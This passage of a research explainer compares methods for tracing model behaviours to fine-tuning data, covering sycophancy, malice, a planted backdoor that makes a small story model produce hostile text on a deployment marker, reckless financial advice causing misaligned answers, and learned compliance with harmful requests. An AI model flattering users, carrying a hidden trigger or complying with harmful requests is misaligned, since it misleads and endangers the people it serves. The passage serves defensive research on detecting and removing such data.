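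The methods ranked differently in other tests. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, projection difference did best on the opinions and the medical advice. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary influence did worse than the three scores based on a concept direction.

Kowal and colleagues also used a collection of real conversations that volunteers wrote, about 2 to 3% of which were toxic. They ranked the conversations by malice and fine-tuned an older Qwen model on the safest ones.

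| Training data | Malice score | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.5 | 38 |
| All conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by projection | 0.8 | 67 |

Plain projection gave the best result here, although it is the crudest of the four scores. Part of the drop in malice may come from using less data, since malice generally rose with the amount of training.

### What projection misses

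Projection can find only examples that resemble the chosen concept. For example, one of the wrong mathematics solutions doubles a number when the problem says to halve it. It contains no malice, so projecting onto a direction for malice is unlikely to single it out, even if training on many such errors makes the model more malicious. Kowal and colleagues found that methods that use gradients were more robust when the training data and the test questions came from very different domains, as they do here.

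Plain projection also gives high scores to content the model already produces. Suppose one training answer has a projection of 3.0 on flattery, and the model's own answer to the same prompt has 2.9. A second training answer has 1.5, and the model's own answer to that prompt has 0.1. Plain projection ranks the first training answer higher, but training on it would teach the model almost nothing new. Projection difference subtracts the model's own score, giving 0.1 and 1.4, so it ranks the second higher. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is why projection difference did well on sycophancy, which the model already showed before fine-tuning.

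Someone also has to choose the concept, and they may not know what to look for if the trigger is hidden. Kowal and colleagues trained a story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a deployment marker appeared in the prompt. They compared the model's internal features before and after this training and selected the new ones without using knowledge of the trigger. Ranking the training examples by their influence on these features gave an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, where a random order would score 0.5. The result is encouraging, but the model was very small, with 33 million parameters, and half of its training examples contained the trigger.

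### Causes that nobody planted

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one because its source is separate from the rest of the data. Rosser and Lee tested both kinds in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They first planted a fault by mixing 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model.

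| Method used to select examples | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Shift in representations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Projection on a concept direction | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model that reads each example | 97.3% | 0% |

The third method compares how fine-tuning shifted the model's representation of each training example with how it shifted the representations of the test questions. It removed slightly less of the bad advice than EK-FAC but reduced misaligned answers much more. The number of planted examples a method finds can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing them. Random variation between training runs may explain part of the difference.

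Rosser and Lee then looked at habits that OLMo-3-7B showed after fine-tuning on 25,000 ordinary examples. It used bold type, presented both sides of a question, and told users that their feelings were valid. For most of these habits, removing the 10% or 25% of examples that any method ranked highest reduced the habit no more than removing random examples did. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such phrases less.

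The model also showed the habits after fine-tuning on coding problems alone, although some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suspect that it had already learned most of them in earlier training, and that any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. If so, methods cannot trace the habits to a small group of fine-tuning examples, because no such group is responsible for them.

Refusing harmful requests was the exception, and the interpretability company Goodfire had success with a related behaviour. Its *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied an earlier OLMo model that learned to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The model had learned this from 378,000 pairs of answers, each labelled with the better answer. The researchers computed the average difference between the representations of compliant answers and refusals, then ranked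 the pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers' representations matched it.

Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than a gradient method or a language-model judge did. Both alternatives did better when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs. In many of the top pairs, the answer marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other refused it. When the researchers switched which answer was marked as better instead of removing the pairs, harmful answers fell by 78% and mathematics performance fell slightly. Scoring all the pairs with the concept direction cost about $30, excluding the cost of building it, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.
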